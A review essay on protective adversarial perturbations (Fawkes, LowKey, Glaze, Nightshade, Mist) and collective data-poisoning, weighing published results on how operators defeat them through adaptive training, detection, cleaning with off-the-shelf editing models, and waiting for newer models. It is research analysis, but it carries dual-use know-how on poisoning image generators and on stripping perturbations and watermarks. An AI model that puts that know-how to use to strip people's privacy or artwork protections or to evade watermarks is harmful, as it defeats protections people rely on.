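Improving one group's treatment can make someone else's worse. Traffic diverted from Leonia goes to another town, and the bank makes more bad loans. A freelancer who gets a "software developer" tag from a hidden symbol may take work from someone who has the skill. Better tags on the photo-sharing site help people find what they search for, but if the site shows only ten pictures, adding one to the results removes another user's. A campaign is easier to defend if it corrects an error than if it only ranks its members above other people.

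Sometimes the classification itself is the harm. Bhange and colleagues improved a gender classifier's accuracy on photographs of faces, but they accept that this doesn't help people who object to any system that guesses gender. Those people may prefer to opt out or contest the system's use.

Collectives also have to deal with free riders. Hardt and colleagues suppose that joining costs $c$ and that people who stay out still get a share $\gamma$ of the benefit. It is then in a person's own interest to join only if

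$$S(\alpha)>\frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $c=0.2$ and outsiders get half the benefit ($\gamma=0.5$), people will join once success exceeds 40%. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, success would have to exceed 200%, which is impossible, so nobody would join out of self-interest alone. Anyone who learns the symbol or receives the perturbation can use it without having contributed, so $\gamma$ may be close to 1. Keeping the symbol secret would help but would make recruiting harder. Test-Time Collective Action is less vulnerable to free-riding because a few dozen contributors can be enough to benefit everyone. Declining orders is more vulnerable because a driver who stays out can accept the work that members refuse.

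In the theorems, influence depends on the number of records, regardless of who controls them. A company with 100 fake profiles therefore has the same influence as 100 freelancers, and it may make fewer mistakes. Kulynych and colleagues recognise that an arms race would favour those with the most knowledge and resources, who are rarely the people who most need protection.

Perturbations meant for correction can also produce false answers. On the CIFAR photographs, they were much better at producing the right class than a wrong one. The difference was small on the gender classifier, where they produced the intended answer almost every time when it was true and 65–85% of the time when it was false.

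### How the operator may respond

An operator can delete unusual symbols, look for groups of similar records, limit queries or close accounts. The dash that worked well in the résumé experiments would be easy to remove because no one else used it. A more common signal is harder to filter out, but the theorem shows that a collective needs more members to use it. These experiments therefore measure what a collective can do before the operator notices.

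Kulynych and colleagues argue that an operator's resistance to outside pressure would at least expose its priorities. This is true only if people can see the resistance. An operator that blocks a public campaign by drivers attracts attention, but it can change how it cleans its data without telling anyone.

Bhange and colleagues point out that the operator may have little reason to resist users who only correct its mistakes. It may have more reason when users compete for money or places. Defences can also hurt people the system already serves badly. Bhange and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, which adds noise to a classifier's inputs to make it more robust. Smoothing reduced but didn't eliminate the benefit of the collective's perturbations, and it made the classifier less accurate on the underserved groups' unaltered pictures.

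## Do protective perturbations survive an operator that responds?

Fawkes and LowKey add protective perturbations to photos of faces before upload, and Glaze and Nightshade add them to artworks. An operator that collects these pictures keeps its copies, so it can respond years after the owner posted them.

### Hiding a face from recognition

A face recognition system usually runs each photo through a feature extractor, a network that turns a face into a list of numbers, and treats faces with similar numbers as the same person. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, use this to teach the system the wrong numbers. If $\Phi$ is the extractor, $x$ the user's photo and $x_T$ a photo of someone who looks very different, Fawkes looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

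$$\min_{\delta}\;\text{dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\,\Phi(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta|<\rho,$$

where $\rho$ limits the visible change. In their illustration, photos of Gwyneth Paltrow take on the features of Patrick Dempsey. An operator that trains on these photos links Paltrow's name to the wrong features, so its model fails to recognise her in a new, unaltered picture from a street camera.

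Shan and colleagues designed Fawkes on the assumption that the operator gathers photos from the public web and wants to recognise many people rather than pursue one. Users also have to alter most of the online pictures of themselves, which is hard when friends and employers post some of them. Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes prevented recognition more than 95% of the time, and every time in tests on services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++.

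Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) objected in *LowKey* that large systems usually keep a gallery of known faces and look for the one whose features are closest to a new photo's, rather than training on each person's photos. LowKey therefore alters a gallery photo to push its features as far as possible from the original's, while limiting how different the picture looks to a person. It does this for four feature extractors at once, both with and without blurring.

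They tested both tools by protecting the gallery photos of 100 people and measuring how often each service recognised those people in new photos.

| Service and test | No protection | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, closest match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, 50 closest matches | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, closest match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The second row matters because police often work from a list of suspects. Fawkes made almost no difference in that row, although it had scored 100% against the same company's service a year earlier. Cherepanova and colleagues point out that the earlier test used a gallery of only 50 images. LowKey's results are much better, but they too come from services whose operators weren't trying to resist it.

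### Misleading an image generator

Anyone can imitate an artist by fine-tuning an open image generator on about 20 of the artist's works, which takes less than 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) defends against this by shifting the features of each artwork towards a different style while leaving its appearance almost unchanged, so that a generator trained on the altered works learns the wrong style.

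Their threat model assumes that the imitator has a good generator, plenty of computing power and access to the artist's work. It also assumes at first that the artist and the imitator use the same feature extractor, since most imitators use the open-source generator Stable Diffusion, but later relaxes this assumption. More than 1,000 artists took part in their surveys, and 93% of those who judged the results rated the protection successful. When only a quarter of an artist's online work was protected, 87% still rated it successful.

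Nightshade interferes with how an image generator learns the meaning of words. For example, an artist alters a picture of a dog so that people still see a dog but the model detects features like those of a cat. If a developer trains the generator on enough of these pictures captioned "dog", it starts to draw the wrong animal. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) explains that a few dozen pictures can be enough, since training collections contain relatively few examples of many concepts. The damage can also spread to related words such as "wolf" and "puppy".

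The aim is also different. *Nightshade* (2023) suggests that such tools could encourage developers to negotiate licences for their training data. This works only if unlicensed pictures are risky to use, so it fails if developers can easily find and discard the altered ones.

### One round or many

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, describe protection as a game and argue that earlier work chose the wrong one. In the static game, the user alters some photos, the operator trains a model on them, and the game ends with a test on an unaltered photo. The user wins if the alterations are small and the model misidentifies the person.

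The dynamic game has many rounds. In each round, the user posts new photos, and the operator can change its method and train on everything it has collected. The user can improve the perturbation on future photos but can't change the photos the operator already has.

Write $A_t$ for the set of models the operator could build from those photos $t$ years after the user posted them. If $x$ is a new photo of the user and $y$ is the user's identity, the user is still safe from all of them only if

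$$f(x)\ne y\qquad\text{for every } f\in A_t.$$

Old methods remain available when new ones appear, so $A_t$ can only grow. If there is a 20% chance each year that someone publishes a method to defeat a particular perturbation, the chance that the perturbation still works after ten years is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. Ten years is a realistic period for faces, because a system trained on photos of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30.

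Once the operator has a method that works on photos from before a certain date, it can train on those and ignore later ones, so it doesn't have to defeat each new version of a tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore reject the idea of an arms race in which better perturbations restore the user's privacy.

### What happened when the operator adapted

The experiment used more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each run, one celebrity stood in for the user, and every photo of that person that the operator would collect was altered with Fawkes or LowKey at its strongest setting. The operator then tried to recognise the person in unaltered photos. The results were averaged over 20 different users.

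The tools worked against an operator that took no special measures. The error rate was 55–77% for protected users, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for unprotected users.

The operator then adapted by applying both tools, which are public, to other people's photos and training its extractor to treat the altered and unaltered versions of a face alike. It didn't need to know how the tools worked. After this training, the error rate for protected users was no higher than for the average user. This is easier than ordinary adversarial training, because the perturbations stay the same whatever the operator does.

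The operator can also look for altered photos. A detector trained on photos of 25 people and tested on photos of 20 other people had 99.8% precision and recall. An operator could then discard the flagged photos and keep any unaltered ones.

Precision would be lower in a real collection, where few photos are altered. If the test contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered photos, the detector wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the unaltered ones. With one altered photo in every 1,000, only about a third of flagged photos would be altered. These false flags hardly matter to an operator that only discards photos, but they would matter a great deal if the police treated a flag as a reason for suspicion, a risk that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raise.

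### Waiting for a better model

An operator can also defeat these tools without knowing they exist. The original Fawkes, released in July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only for the extractor it was designed against. An April 2021 update caused a 100% error rate on its own target extractor and fooled several others, but it failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace and the other standard face recognition models, but it failed against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general image model, that researchers had fine-tuned on faces. CLIP and LowKey both appeared in January 2021.

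The update didn't protect people who had already used the first version. When half of a user's photos carried the old perturbation and half the new one, the error rate was only 6%, even on the extractor that the new version fooled every time. The system looks for the closest match, so one usable photo can be enough to identify someone. For the same reason, posting a single unaltered photo largely removed the protection, and most people already have some online. An operator could also use photos from before the first tools existed.

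An operator could resist perturbations without making recognition less accurate. The CLIP model was slightly worse than the best face recognition models on ordinary photos, but the operator could reserve it for cases where its main model was unsure. With the threshold the paper used, fewer than 2% of ordinary photos needed both models.

The experiments made the operator's task easier in some ways, because only one person used a tool at a time and the photos came from tidy collections. They also helped the user, who had altered every photo and had to escape only the closest match rather than a list of 50. A tool that used a different secret perturbation method for each person might resist an operator that trains on the tool's output, but nobody had built one, and it would still be vulnerable to an operator that waits.

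### Why a disguise reverses the order

Someone who wears specially printed glasses in front of a camera acts after the operator has installed its model. The wearer can choose glasses that fool that model, and they only have to work on that occasion. The wearer can also change the glasses if the operator changes its model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that evasion at recognition time therefore favours the person being watched.

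In practice the advantage may be small. The Fawkes paper points out that such disguises tend to be conspicuous and that their designers needed full access to the model, which a passer-by doesn't have. The advantage also disappears if the operator keeps the recording, because the operator can run a better model on the same footage a year later, when the wearer can no longer change the disguise.

### Testing the tools for artists

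In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. For each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, they trained a generator on 18 protected works and used it to generate images from ten prompts. Five paid online raters compared each image with one from a generator trained on the same artist's unprotected works, judging which looked better and which was closer to the artist's style.

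Raters would choose the image from the protected works about 50% of the time if a tool had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

For Glaze, they chose it 30% of the time even when the researchers made no attempt to remove the protection, while the figures in the original Glaze study imply at most 10%. The rates probably differ because Hönig and colleagues used a different standard training script with slightly different settings. An artist cannot control which script an imitator uses.

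They then cleaned the pictures with widely available software before training. The best single method reached a median of more than 40% for all three tools and worked about as well for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%). This answers an objection Glaze's designers had made to an earlier removal method, that it worked poorly for artists whose work the generator didn't already know.

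Hönig and colleagues also let the imitator try four methods and keep the best result for each image. Raters then preferred the imitator's images to those made from unprotected works, but this comparison is less informative because the images from unprotected works came from only one attempt each. If each of four attempts had an independent 30% chance of being preferred, at least one would be preferred 76% of the time.

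The raters weren't artists, because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached didn't want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. The Glaze study did use artists, who may notice differences that other people miss. But if ordinary buyers can't tell the difference, an imitator can still take an artist's customers.

The protection also varied widely between artists, and the tools gave artists no way to check their own case.

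### Removal with general-purpose software

Most earlier methods for removing perturbations were tailored to one kind of protection. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (February 2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, found that such tailoring is no longer necessary. In eight case studies covering six protection schemes, they used ordinary image-editing models without adapting them to any scheme. Four of the case studies compared this approach with specialised removal tools.

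The table shows results for the editing model judged best in each case. The tests allow different rates of false alarms, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

| Scheme | Measure | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable, against face manipulation | Faces that a generator reproduced recognisably | 0% | 78% |
| SIREN, to trace use in training | Generated images traced to protected works | 100% | 2% |
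| PRC watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 26% |
| Tree-Ring watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 68% |
| VINE watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 88% |
| Mist, against style imitation | Images with Van Gogh among a classifier's top three guesses | 1% | 75% |

The results are strongest for SIREN and UnGANable. VINE mostly survived the general approach, but a small edit that exploits a flaw in its design cut detection to 7%. The Mist result is less clear, because Van Gogh was the classifier's first guess for only 4% of images.

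A small user study of Mist with pictures of cats found no significant difference between images generated from protected and unprotected pictures, even before any attempt to remove the protection. The study therefore can't show that removing the protection restored anything Mist had taken away.

Pleimling and colleagues then let two protectors respond by building the editing model into the process that computes the perturbation. For UnGANable, the protection survived removal on only 17% of a small set of images. For SIREN, removal still reduced detection from 99% to 0%. Knowing the removal method in advance didn't help much here, though protectors may find better ways to prepare for it.

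None of the eight case studies covers Fawkes, LowKey, Glaze or Nightshade. Martin and colleagues found that perturbations from Glaze and Nightshade follow the structure of the picture and remain consistently detectable, and that applying one tool after the other makes the perturbations easier to detect.

The effect of detection depends on what the artist wants. If she only wants to keep her work out of a training collection, she succeeds when the developer detects her altered pictures and discards them. But if she uses Nightshade to make developers pay for licences, easy detection removes most of the pressure on them. A determined imitator who detects Glaze is likely to clean the picture rather than discard it.

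### How many protections have faced a real response?

In an August 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that most protections have faced mainly static or weakly adaptive opponents. Of the 15 methods they list for preventing generators from learning from images, they rate 11 "non-adaptive", including Glaze and Nightshade. This is a little harsh on Glaze, whose designers tested countermeasures and reported more than 85% success against them. But Hönig and colleagues found much worse results for Glaze after small changes to those countermeasures.

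Testing is more demanding for methods that try to stop an already trained generator from editing a picture or reusing someone's face. The survey's table lists 34 of these methods, and 18 have been tested against a countermeasure aimed at the protection. The table records only that a test took place, not whether the protection held, and at least one of the 18 became weaker when researchers cleaned the images. The survey found no evidence of sustained use in practice for any of the 34.

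Some newer methods, such as StyleGuard (2025), try to withstand cleaning. In November 2026, *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues) compared StyleGuard and five other methods on 300 artworks. Its main finding is that the same method at the same strength protects some artworks far better than others, and that artworks that are hard to protect with one method tend to be hard to protect with all six.

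This makes it possible to predict protection before an artwork is posted. Their system, PATINA, runs one short trial on the artwork and estimates how well each method would work at each strength. It then chooses the weakest perturbation predicted to be sufficient. By one measure of style, 18% of artworks fell below the chosen level of protection when all had the same setting, compared with 4% under PATINA at the same average visibility. Among the hardest quarter of artworks, the share fell from 48% to 3%.

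These figures assume that the imitator doesn't clean the pictures. After the strongest cleaning method from the 2024 study, the best single method at full strength kept only 54% of artworks above the level. PATINA can also predict whether an artwork will stay above the level after cleaning, and it gave a warning for 48% of the artworks. With the method PATINA chose for each artwork at full strength, 33% of the artworks with a warning stayed above the level, compared with 74% of the others.

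A warning like this gives artists some of the information that earlier tools did not provide, but about a quarter of the artworks without a warning still failed. The threshold for passing is also low. Kang and colleagues set it where raters judged only about half of the generated images to be failed imitations, either in the wrong style or too badly damaged, and an imitator can generate many images and keep the good ones. PATINA can also learn to predict the effect only of cleaning methods that already exist.

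### Is partial protection worth having?

People who defend these tools can accept all this and reply that a protection is useful even if an operator can defeat it. Zhang and colleagues take a similar view. They want researchers to stop promising complete prevention and to measure the burden a protection places on an operator, such as the extra data and computing power the operator needs.

The cost of removing perturbations matters more to some operators than to others. If cleaning a picture costs a tenth of a cent, someone who wants to imitate one artist from 20 pictures pays two cents. A developer with 5 billion pictures would pay $5 million to clean them all, though it could spend much less by discarding the ones a detector flags. Perturbations are therefore more likely to inconvenience a large developer than the individual imitator Glaze was mainly designed to stop. For face recognition,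 an operator pays once to train a resistant model and can then use it on everyone.

The tools do hinder careless operators. LowKey almost completely defeated two commercial services, and Glaze lowered the raters' preference from an expected 50% to 30% when nobody tried to remove it. But operators can undo this protection by accident. Installing a newer model defeats Fawkes even if the operator doesn't know about it, and an imitator can weaken Glaze by choosing a different training script.

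Perturbations that only delay the operator are easier to justify for art than for faces. A delay of several months may save an artist some commissions if an imitation would compete with their work this year. Someone hiding from a stalker needs protection for as long as their face stays recognisable, and the operator can keep the photos that long.

The developers of Mist and Glaze released version 2.0 of each tool after Hönig and colleagues had finished their user study, but the same removal methods still worked. Hönig and colleagues told the developers about their results before publication, and Glaze's developers then released version 2.1, which targets those methods. Such an update can protect new work, which may help an artist whose style is changing. It can't protect pictures that imitators have already saved, and weakly protected older works make imitation easier.

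Radiya-Dixit et al. and Hönig et al. weigh these benefits against the harm of false confidence. Someone who would have kept their pictures offline may post them because they trust the tool, and is then worse off than if the tool had never existed.

Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on how well the tool works and how many people it persuades to post. Suppose imitators copy 50% of artists who post unprotected work and 40% of those who use the tool. The tool then prevents 10 cases of copying for every 100 artists who would have posted anyway, and adds 40 for every 100 who post only because of it. It increases copying overall if it persuades more than one artist to post for every four who would have posted anyway. If the tool instead reduced the risk of being copied to 10%, it would increase copying only if it persuaded more than four artists to post for every one who would have posted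 anyway.

Neither group measured how many people a tool persuades to post, but the Glaze survey suggests that the number could be large. More than 95% of the artists posted their work online, and 53% of those expected to remove some of it or post less because of AI imitation. Of the artists who expected to cut back, 55% thought it would significantly affect their careers. Such an artist might reasonably accept a 40% risk of imitation, provided that using the tool doesn't make her think the risk is close to zero.
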